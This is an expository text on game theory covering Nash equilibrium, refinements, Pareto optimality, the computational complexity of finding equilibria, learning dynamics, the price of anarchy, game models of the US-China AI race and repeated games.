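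None of this holds for games in general. Two drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if each follows a different equilibrium. In the fare game, the passenger's equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of −2 against the inspector's equilibrium strategy, but −3.2 if the inspector always checks. Buying a ticket gives −2 for certain, so a cautious passenger might well prefer it.

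### Why anyone would play an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players would have to know for their play to be in equilibrium. They start with an easy case, in which every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. The players' choices then form an equilibrium. This is almost a restatement of the definition, and it doesn't explain how the players learn each other's choices.

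Aumann and Brandenburger interpret mixed equilibria in a way that removes the oddity in the fare game, because nobody has to randomise. The passenger makes a definite choice, and the "one in five" is the inspector's uncertainty about it, which they call a conjecture. For two players, they prove that if both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the inspector thinks the passenger is as likely to dodge as not, and the passenger knows this. The passenger then knows that a rational inspector will check, so can't also believe that the chance of a check is one in four. In general, any action that Column thinks Row might take must be a best response to Row's conjecture about Column, since Column knows that conjecture and knows that Row is rational. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the two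 conjectures meet the condition for an equilibrium.

The conditions are stronger for three or more players. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information does. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. For example, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt decides whether to bet that their coins will match. The bet pays him 3 if they match and 0 if they don't, and not betting pays him 2. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines it. But if he thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and that the two match three-quarters of the time, he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. The outcome is then not an equilibrium, even though everyone is rational and agrees about the odds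 for each coin. Without a common prior, this can happen even when the players' rationality and all their conjectures are common knowledge.

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how people might know each other's conjectures with a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, but they caution against making too much of the example. They also point out that their conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, because players can reach one by chance while knowing very little.

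If we don't assume that players know each other's conjectures, we get a weaker concept, rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984. To find the rationalizable strategies, we delete every strategy that isn't a best response to any belief about what the other players will do. We then repeat this, allowing only beliefs about the strategies that are left, until we can delete no more. The remaining strategies are the ones players might choose if their rationality and the payoffs are common knowledge. In the prisoner's dilemma only defection remains, but in the fare game we can't delete anything. The passenger can dodge the fare because he believes that the inspector won't check, because the inspector expects a ticket, because the inspector thinks that the passenger is afraid of a check, and so on. Two drivers can crash even if both are rational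 and each believes the other is.

Rationality alone is therefore a poor reason to expect an equilibrium. The players also need correct expectations about each other's strategies, which might come from custom, conversation or experience.

### Too many equilibria

A game can have several Nash equilibria, so even players who intend to play one may not know which to choose. The two drivers' game has three: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin to pick a side. Robert Wilson proved that almost every game has an odd number of equilibria, a theorem that Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) use in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*.

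Game theorists have tried to rule out implausible equilibria by adding conditions, called refinements. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the existing firm gets 2. If it enters, the existing firm can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which leaves each with −1. If the newcomer stays out and the existing firm plans to fight any entry, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because the plan is never carried out. But if the newcomer did enter, the existing firm would do better by sharing, so its threat to fight is not credible. Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium (1965) requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Only "enter, and share" meets this condition. Selten's later trembling-hand refinement requires each strategy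 to remain a best response when the other players have some tiny chance of making mistakes.

Refinements like these don't rule out either of the drivers' equilibria, since keeping left and keeping right are both strict and neither involves a threat. John Harsanyi and Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between strict equilibria, and a version of the stag hunt shows how the criteria can select different ones. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

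| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is payoff dominant because it gives each hunter more than the other pure equilibrium does. Both hunting hare is risk dominant, roughly meaning it is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what the other will do. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against that opponent, hare gives an average of 3 and stag gives 2. A hunter should prefer stag only if they are more than 75% confident that the other will hunt stag.

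Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in their 1988 theory, but Harsanyi later changed his mind. I think the disagreement is hard to settle from the payoffs alone, because hunters who have caught stags together for years have good reason to be 75% confident that the other will hunt stag, and strangers may not.

### Deviations by groups

The definition considers only one player switching at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma both players would gain if they switched together, and it may seem perverse to call mutual defection stable when everyone involved wants to leave it. (A strong equilibrium, which no group can leave to the benefit of all its members, avoids this but often doesn't exist.)

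The usual reply is that a joint switch requires an agreement, and either player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. Coalition-proof equilibrium therefore counts a group's deviation only if its members would then stick to it. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, but hunting hare is not, because two hunters who agreed to switch to stag would each have a reason to keep their word. The objection is therefore weak in the prisoner's dilemma but much stronger in the stag hunt, provided that the hunters can talk.

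### The difficulty of finding one

For two-player constant-sum games, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly by linear programming, even with thousands of actions. For other games, nobody knows a method that is always fast. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to games with two players.

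PPAD is a class of search problems that are all guaranteed to have a solution for the same reason. Each can be represented as a finite set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. We are given a point with an arrow out and none in, and we have to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given point can't go on forever or run back into itself. A short program can compute the neighbours of any point, but there may be 2¹⁰⁰ points, so following the path could take longer than the age of the universe. A problem is in PPAD if we can efficiently translate it into a search of this kind, and it is PPAD-complete if we can also efficiently translate every problem in PPAD into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in the class.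 Most computer scientists think no such method exists (P ≠ PPAD), but nobody has proved it.

Deciding whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium is harder still. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve the thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems in the class NP.

Fast algorithms guarantee only rough approximations of a Nash equilibrium. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best guarantees in terms of ε, the most any player could gain by switching strategy, as a fraction of the payoff range. For two players ε is about 0.31, so a player may still be able to gain nearly a third of the range. For three players it is about 0.5, and as the number of players grows it approaches 1, which is no guarantee.

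There is also evidence that much better guarantees are impossible. Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, below some fixed ε, the time needed to find an ε-approximate equilibrium in a game with n actions per player grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. With 1,000 actions and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps. Deng and colleagues extended this kind of result to every ε below 1, for games with a large enough fixed number of players. Their result holds even if the algorithm may leave a fixed share of the players, say 90%, with any incentive to deviate, however large.

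Both results assume that finding the end of the path takes close to exponential time. This assumption is modelled on the exponential time hypothesis, which is the same assumption about a standard logic problem. In recent preprints, OpenAI and Anthropic give algorithms for that problem that are faster than the hypothesis allows. Deng and colleagues note that these algorithms save too little time to contradict the assumption about paths. Even so, the assumption looks less safe than it did. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on it. An earlier theorem showed that, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy most players even approximately in certain large, sparsely connected games. Deng and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of the conjecture.

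If a computer can't find an equilibrium, there is less reason to expect people or markets to reach one. However, these hardness results concern the worst case. Older algorithms such as Lemke–Howson usually work well in practice, and many games have a structure that makes an equilibrium easy to find. Still, some hard cases are ordinary games, such as two-against-two games in which teammates share a payoff and one team's gain is the other's loss. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete if the error has to shrink as the game grows.

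### Learning that never settles

Another answer is that players will reach an equilibrium through experience, without needing to compute it. The oldest model of this is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950. Each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as in the past, and plays a best response. Julia Robinson soon proved that in two-player zero-sum games the frequencies of the players' actions converge to an equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the frequencies do not converge. The players cycle through the same action pairs, staying at each pair for longer and longer.

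Later results were more general. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell considered players who see only their own payoffs and the history of play. According to *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026), their 2003 theorem shows that no learning process for such players can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in all games, even when the equilibrium is unique. In its survey of the field, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes many standard learning rules that cycle or become chaotic. Some do so even in zero-sum games, where their average over time can look well behaved.

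*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the same work, proves that there is a game for which no rule of a certain kind converges to equilibrium. The theorem covers any deterministic, continuous rule that moves players from one mixed profile to the next and leaves them in place once they reach an equilibrium. Convergence here means that some continuous measure of the distance still to go keeps falling until play reaches an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

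The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop of six straight segments in the four-dimensional space of mixed profiles. A rule that converged to equilibrium from every starting point would move the whole space into a thin tube around this loop. By a topological argument, the tube would then have the same basic shape as the whole space. No such rule exists, because the tube forms a ring with a hole in the middle, while the space has no holes.

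This striking theorem has a narrow scope because it relies on games with a loop of equilibria. Almost no games have one, and a tiny random change to the payoffs nearly always destroys it. For games without such coincidences in their payoffs, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges: choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players would have to know that equilibrium already, so they would still face the PPAD problem of finding one. A second theorem in the paper, on approximate equilibria, covers a non-vanishing share of games and holds for ε up to about 0.09, but it assumes that players also stop moving at every approximate equilibrium.

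Biggar and colleagues therefore think that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that P would equal PPAD if some rule reached an equilibrium in every game and players could always compute its next step quickly. Such a rule could take exponentially many steps, so the known hardness of finding equilibria doesn't prove the conjecture. They prove special cases, including one for rules that move straight to an equilibrium, and show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to establish the full conjecture. Nobody has yet found a rule that meets the conjecture's conditions or shown that none exists.

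Randomness gets around the impossibility theorem. Players who keep jumping to random profiles will eventually reach a good approximate equilibrium, but this may take exponentially long. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that, with enough players, a simple learning process reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. However, that fraction is taken over all possible games, and the games people actually play are not a random sample of them.

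Many researchers have responded by adopting other solution concepts. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), they usually moved to looser ones such as correlated equilibrium, in which players may condition their actions on a shared signal. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, go further and define the outcome of a game as wherever learning ends up, including cycles. Their chain recurrent set contains every profile to which play can return if we allow arbitrarily small nudges along the way. In the fare game, this could be a whole loop of dodging and checking, which may well describe real passengers and inspectors better than constant rates of one in five and one in four. But the set depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs, so predicting play this way requires knowing how the players learn.

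## How Pareto optimality and Nash equilibrium relate

An outcome can be a Nash equilibrium without being Pareto optimal, like mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, or Pareto optimal without being an equilibrium, like mutual cooperation. An outcome can also be both or neither, as in chicken, a third standard game. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, they crash and get 0 each.

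The table lists the four cells of each of the three games, with Row's payoff first. The "soft" actions are cooperating, hunting stag and swerving, and the "hard" actions are defecting, hunting hare and driving on.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both soft | 3, 3 (optimal) | 4, 4 (optimal, equilibrium) | 6, 6 (optimal) |
| Row soft, Column hard | 0, 5 (optimal) | 0, 3 (neither) | 2, 7 (optimal, equilibrium) |
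| Row hard, Column soft | 5, 0 (optimal) | 3, 0 (neither) | 7, 2 (optimal, equilibrium) |
| Both hard | 1, 1 (equilibrium) | 3, 3 (equilibrium) | 0, 0 (neither) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is the only cell of the payoff matrix that isn't Pareto optimal. The stag hunt has two pure equilibria, only one of which is Pareto optimal. In chicken, both pure equilibria are Pareto optimal, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, so requiring Pareto optimality doesn't determine who swerves.

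Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and driving on has the same expected payoff, 2/3 × 7. The drivers crash one time in nine. This equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, because both drivers would get 6 if they both swerved for certain. Yet its total expected payoff is about 9.33, compared with 9 in either pure equilibrium, so an inefficient equilibrium can have higher welfare than an efficient one.

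### Pure conflict and pure common interest

In a constant-sum game, every outcome is Pareto optimal. Suppose the payoffs always add up to c. If outcome y dominated outcome x, somebody would get more at y and nobody would get less, so the payoffs at y would add up to more than c, which is impossible. Expected payoffs also add up to c, so the proof covers mixed strategies. The Pareto criterion therefore can't be used to distinguish good play from bad in chess, whereas in equilibrium, by the minimax theorem, each side gets the most it can guarantee.

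In a common-payoff game, every Pareto optimal profile is a Nash equilibrium. All players get the same payoff, so one profile Pareto dominates another exactly when its payoff is higher. No profile has a higher payoff than a Pareto optimal one, so no player can gain by switching strategies alone.

A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose two friends get 2 each if they both go to the café, 1 each if they both go to the park, and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the park is an equilibrium, because a friend who went to the café alone would get 0 instead of 1. It is not Pareto optimal, because both would get more if they both went to the café.

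Even when several equilibria are equally good and none is better, the players may fail to reach one of them. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision-maker's choice of the best combination of actions gives the right value for a central planner, but leaves out which of several best combinations each player will aim for. He also notes that independent learners who occasionally choose at random tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another one would give everybody a higher payoff.

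### Effects on other people

The condition for equilibrium compares a player's payoff before and after a switch, and leaves out the effect on other players, which economists call an externality. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to defecting against a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. Against a defector, the same switch gains the player 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 4. In chicken, a driver who stops swerving while the other still swerves gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 4.

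We can test this explanation by supposing that each player cares about the sum of both payoffs, which turns the games into common-payoff games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared payoff is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so cooperating is now the dominant action. In chicken, it is 12 if both swerve, 9 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so the only pure equilibrium is for both to swerve.

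In the stag hunt, by contrast, both hunting hare is still an equilibrium even if the hunters are perfectly altruistic, because each hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Their total payoff is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if only one hunts stag. If both are hunting hare, a hunter who switched to stag alone would lower the total from 6 to 3.

### Why inefficiency is typical in smooth games

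In many games, players choose an amount instead of picking from a short list. Suppose two neighbours look after a shared garden, and neighbour i works xᵢ hours. Each enjoys the garden according to total hours and finds the work increasingly tiring:

uᵢ = 2(x₁ + x₂) − xᵢ².

When neighbour i works xᵢ hours, a little more work changes i's own payoff at the rate 2 − 2xᵢ. This rate is zero at xᵢ = 1, so in equilibrium each neighbour works one hour and gets 3. If one of them works 1.1 hours instead, that neighbour's payoff falls only to 2.99, while the other's rises to 3.2. If both work 1.1 hours, each gets 3.19, and if both work two hours, each gets 4.

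The same argument works for almost any smooth payoffs. At an equilibrium where no player's choice is at the limit of its range, each player's payoff has zero slope with respect to their own choice, so a small change barely lowers it. The same change usually affects the other player's payoff much more. With two players, both can therefore gain if each makes a small change in the direction that helps the other.

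For n players who each choose one number, a profile inside their ranges can be Pareto optimal only if some weighted sum of their payoffs has zero slope with respect to each player's number. This gives n equations, but only the n − 1 ratios between the weights are free, so the equations normally have no solution. The economist Pradeep Dubey proved in 1986 that Nash equilibria inside the players' ranges are inefficient for all but exceptional smooth payoff functions. In the exceptional cases, a tiny random change to the payoffs would nearly always make such equilibria inefficient.

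Constant-sum games are among the exceptions, because one player's payoff is a constant minus the other's, so both are flat in the same places. The theorem is also consistent with the efficient pure equilibria in the stag hunt and chicken. These lie at a corner of the players' ranges, where each plays one action with probability 1. A hunter who moves 1% of the probability from stag to hare loses 0.01 in expected payoff, so the payoff is not flat there.

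### The price of anarchy

Dubey's theorem doesn't show how much people lose. In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a measure of this loss, now called the price of anarchy. For costs, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For payoffs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium has the best possible total.

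The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Everyone in a town drives to the same place and can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it.

1. The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, and takes less if anybody is on the wide road. In equilibrium everyone therefore uses the narrow road, and the average journey takes one hour.
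2. If a share x use the narrow road and the rest use the wide one, the average journey takes x · x + (1 − x) · 1 hours.
3. This changes with x at the rate 2x − 1, so it is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour.
4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

Splitting the traffic equally is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium. Drivers on the narrow road save half an hour, and those on the wide road still take an hour. Because the drivers on the wide road gain nothing, the equilibrium is weakly but not strongly Pareto optimal. If everyone tosses a coin to choose a road, each driver's expected journey falls to 45 minutes, but each would then do better by always taking the narrow road.

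Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst ratio for any road network if the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic. The ratio can be much larger if delays rise more steeply. For example, if the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, it has almost no delay until it is almost full. The average journey is shortest when about 79% of the traffic takes that road. It then lasts about 0.28 hours, which makes the ratio about 3.5.

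Utilities, unlike journey times, have no natural zero or common unit. An hour is the same length for everyone, although it may matter more to some people than to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. Adding 10 to every payoff changes nobody's preferences or choices, but it lowers the price of anarchy to 26/22, or about 1.18. The ratio is therefore informative only when the units mean something outside the game.

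### Equilibria that groups can't improve on

Another approach is to build efficiency into the definition of equilibrium. In Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium (1959), no group of players, of any size, can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. This condition is the definition of Nash equilibrium when applied to single players, and weak Pareto optimality when applied to the group of all players.

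With two players, the only groups are each player alone and the pair together, so a strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is weakly Pareto optimal. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is a strong equilibrium, as are the two pure equilibria of chicken, but the prisoner's dilemma has none.

With three players, an outcome can be both an equilibrium and Pareto optimal without being a strong equilibrium. Suppose three people share a dollar by each naming a division. If at least two name the same one, it takes effect, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Everyone naming equal shares is an equilibrium, since one person can't change the result, and it is Pareto optimal, since no money is wasted. But any two people could both gain by naming half each for themselves and nothing for the third. This game has no strong equilibrium, because in every outcome some pair gets less than the whole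 dollar between them and could name a division that gives both more.

Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced coalition-proof equilibrium in 1987 and defined it by building up from small groups. A single player's switch counts if it is a best response. A larger group's switch counts only if no smaller group within it would then make a further switch that itself counts. In a two-player game, a coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium beats for both players. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma therefore qualifies, but both players hunting hare in the stag hunt does not.

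A strong equilibrium is always at least weakly Pareto efficient. Coalition-proof equilibria describe what players could agree on without enforcement, but they can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. Coalition-proofness is therefore not enough to show that an outcome is good for the players. Repetition and contracts can make better agreements hold, but they do so by changing the game.

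### Two meanings of "Pareto-Nash equilibrium"

Some researchers use "Pareto-Nash equilibrium" to mean an equilibrium that is efficient for the group. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011), for example, defines a Pareto Nash equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto optimal. The term has a different meaning in work on agents with several objectives.

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, give the example of traffic lights at two neighbouring junctions. Each controller wants to get many cars through and treat its queues fairly, and cars that leave one junction join the queues at the other. They call a strategy profile a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if no controller, acting alone, can improve one of its own objectives without worsening another of its own. Because this condition applies to each controller's objectives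 separately, both controllers might still do better on every objective if they changed their plans together.

When each player has only one objective, the definition reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium, so mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium in this sense but not in the other.

Lin and colleagues prove that Pareto-Nash equilibria always exist in games with finitely many players, states, actions and steps. They assign positive weights to each player's objectives and add up that player's weighted rewards, which gives an ordinary game with a Nash equilibrium. Because the weights are positive, that equilibrium is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the original game.

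Every Pareto-Nash equilibrium also arises in this way from some set of strictly positive weights. Sums with strictly positive weights can miss some Pareto optimal points, such as the end of a quarter-circle. But once the other players' strategies are fixed, the results one player can reach form a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and every Pareto optimal point of such a shape maximises a sum with strictly positive weights. Existing methods for ordinary games can therefore find these equilibria, though which one they find depends on the weights.

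### The difficulty of finding an efficient equilibrium

A designer who wants a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium may find it hard to learn whether a game has one, let alone compute it. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even in symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same actions and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs.

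Their proof turns a logic problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that we can set its variables to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause is a condition such as "x is true or y is false". In the game, each player can name a variable, a setting for one variable ("x is true"), or a clause, or can take a fallback action.

- If both players choose the fallback, each gets 0. This is always an equilibrium, and never a Pareto optimal one, because both get 1 if they name compatible settings.
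- If some assignment of the n variables satisfies the formula, the players have another equilibrium. Each names one of the n correct settings at random, and each gets 1.
- Naming a variable pays 2, unless the opponent names a setting for that variable, in which case it pays 2 − n. If the opponent covers every variable equally often, this averages exactly 1, so it isn't worth doing. If the opponent neglects some variable, it pays more than 1.
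- Naming a clause pays 2 unless the opponent names a setting that makes the clause true. If the opponent's settings leave a clause unsatisfied, naming that clause always pays 2, which breaks the equilibrium.

The game therefore has a Pareto optimal equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-hard. By the same construction, deciding whether any equilibrium reaches the highest possible total payoff is also NP-hard. Counting equilibria is hard too, because the game has one more equilibrium than the formula has satisfying assignments.

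With three players, deciding whether a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium exists is even harder, as far as anyone knows. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists it as equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is equally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) uses one construction for both problems. It starts from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any equilibrium gives everyone a payoff of exactly 0, and adds an equilibrium that gives everyone −1. The added equilibrium is neither Pareto optimal nor strong, while any other equilibrium is both.

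Restricting players to pure strategies helps if the payoffs fit in a table, since a computer can check every cell. But a game with many players may have too many cells to list, even if its description is short. For such games, *Pure Nash Equilibria* shows that deciding whether a Pareto optimal pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even under severe restrictions, and that the same question for strong equilibria belongs to a class believed to be harder than NP.

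### Approximate equilibria after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A designer might settle for an approximate equilibrium whose welfare is close to the best available, since this is easier to find. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game with n actions per player has an ε-approximate equilibrium that uses only about log n different actions per player. A computer can search all such strategies for an approximate equilibrium with high welfare in time n raised to a multiple of log n.

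Several theorems indicate that nothing much faster is possible, but they rest on different assumptions. One assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT (satisfiability with at most three literals per clause) with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms of October 2026 refute it. The bounds for approximate equilibria fall into three groups.

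Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, used the refuted hypothesis to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with near-best welfare takes time of about n^(log n), for ε up to nearly 1/8. They derived similar bounds for other questions, such as whether an approximate equilibrium gives both players at least a certain payoff. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein had used the same hypothesis to prove an earlier bound for much smaller ε.

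**Bounds based on hidden cliques.** Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer instead assumed that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) makes the same assumption for a looser kind of equilibrium that learning algorithms can reach. The new algorithms don't refute the assumption.

**Bounds based on the PPAD version of the hypothesis.** Rubinstein's bound, which covers both good and bad equilibria, rests on the assumption about following paths. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) says it is far from clear whether that assumption is true, although it has some support because algorithms that can only look up one point of the path at a time need exponentially many look-ups.

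The theorems in the first group are still correct as conditional statements, but their condition is false, so they no longer show that the problems are hard, and they don't show that the problems are easy either. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this point about all the results that relied on the hypothesis. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) time, which is only slightly less than exponential.

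A weaker assumption can probably replace the old one. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out algorithms that take time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithm is too slow to contradict this hypothesis, and the paper proves that many of the old bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent.

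They don't discuss equilibria, but their argument seems to apply here too. The proof by Deligkas and colleagues turns a formula of size s into a game with roughly n = 2^√s actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Since log n is about √s, an algorithm that found good equilibria in time n^((log n)^0.9) would take time 2^((√s)^1.9) = 2^(s^0.95), which is fast enough to refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The same reasoning works for any power below 1 in place of 0.9. Fast algorithms therefore still seem unable to find good approximate equilibria in the worst case. The NP-hardness of the exact problem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

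### Which game describes the AI race?

Writers use these games to argue about whether the United States and China could agree to slow their AI competition, but they disagree about which game applies. China-US Focus presents AI governance as a prisoner's dilemma and cites the American turn from regulation to rapid development as an example of self-interest harming the collective interest. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) see a stag hunt, in which part of the "stag" is avoiding mistakes such as escalation because one side overestimates the other's threat. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

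*A Theory of International AI Coordination* argues that the payoffs from cooperating and defecting determine which of these models applies. An example with invented numbers shows how a small change can switch the model. Suppose that, leaving disasters aside, each country gets 6 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. We then add an expected loss of 5 for each country from an AI disaster that would hit both, and vary which choices create the danger.

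| When the danger arises | Both restrain | Only Column races | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6, 6 | 0, 10 | 4, 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| If anyone races | 6, 6 | −5, 5 | −1, −1 | Stag hunt |
| Only if both race | 6, 6 | 0, 10 | −1, −1 | Chicken |
| Once for each country that races | 6, 6 | −5, 5 | −6, −6 | Restraint is dominant |

Mutual restraint is Pareto optimal in every row, but it is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt and in the last row. The writers therefore disagree largely about facts that game theory can't establish, namely how dangerous the technology is and whether one careful country is safe while the other races.

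The game also determines what an agreement would have to do. In the stag hunt above, a country should restrain itself only if it is more than 80% confident that the other will. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly holds that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence wouldn't be enough, because a country that was certain of the other's restraint would still race. In chicken, confidence would make restraint less likely, because a country does best by racing when the other holds back.

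The countries' positions needn't be symmetrical either. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since it would preserve the balance of power. A country far ahead may not see the same advantage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. If that is right, the value of "both restrain" to China depends on where each country stops, so it isn't a single outcome with one pair of payoffs. If both governments cared only about their lead over the other, the game would be constant-sum. Every outcome, including an all-out race, would be Pareto optimal, and the two sides would have nothing to gain from negotiating.

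## Making efficient outcomes stable

An agreement to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma isn't self-enforcing, so players who want stable cooperation have to change the game. They can play it repeatedly, follow a shared signal, make commitments the other side can check, let a third party act for them, or attach payments to actions. Each of these changes requires something the original game lacks, such as patience or a trusted outsider.

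### Repetition

Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be another round.

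Let both players use permanent retaliation: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round.

1. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
2. Defecting now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The threat is credible because defecting forever is an equilibrium of the remaining rounds. But the argument fails if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round whatever has happened, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

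The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff can be achieved in some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game.

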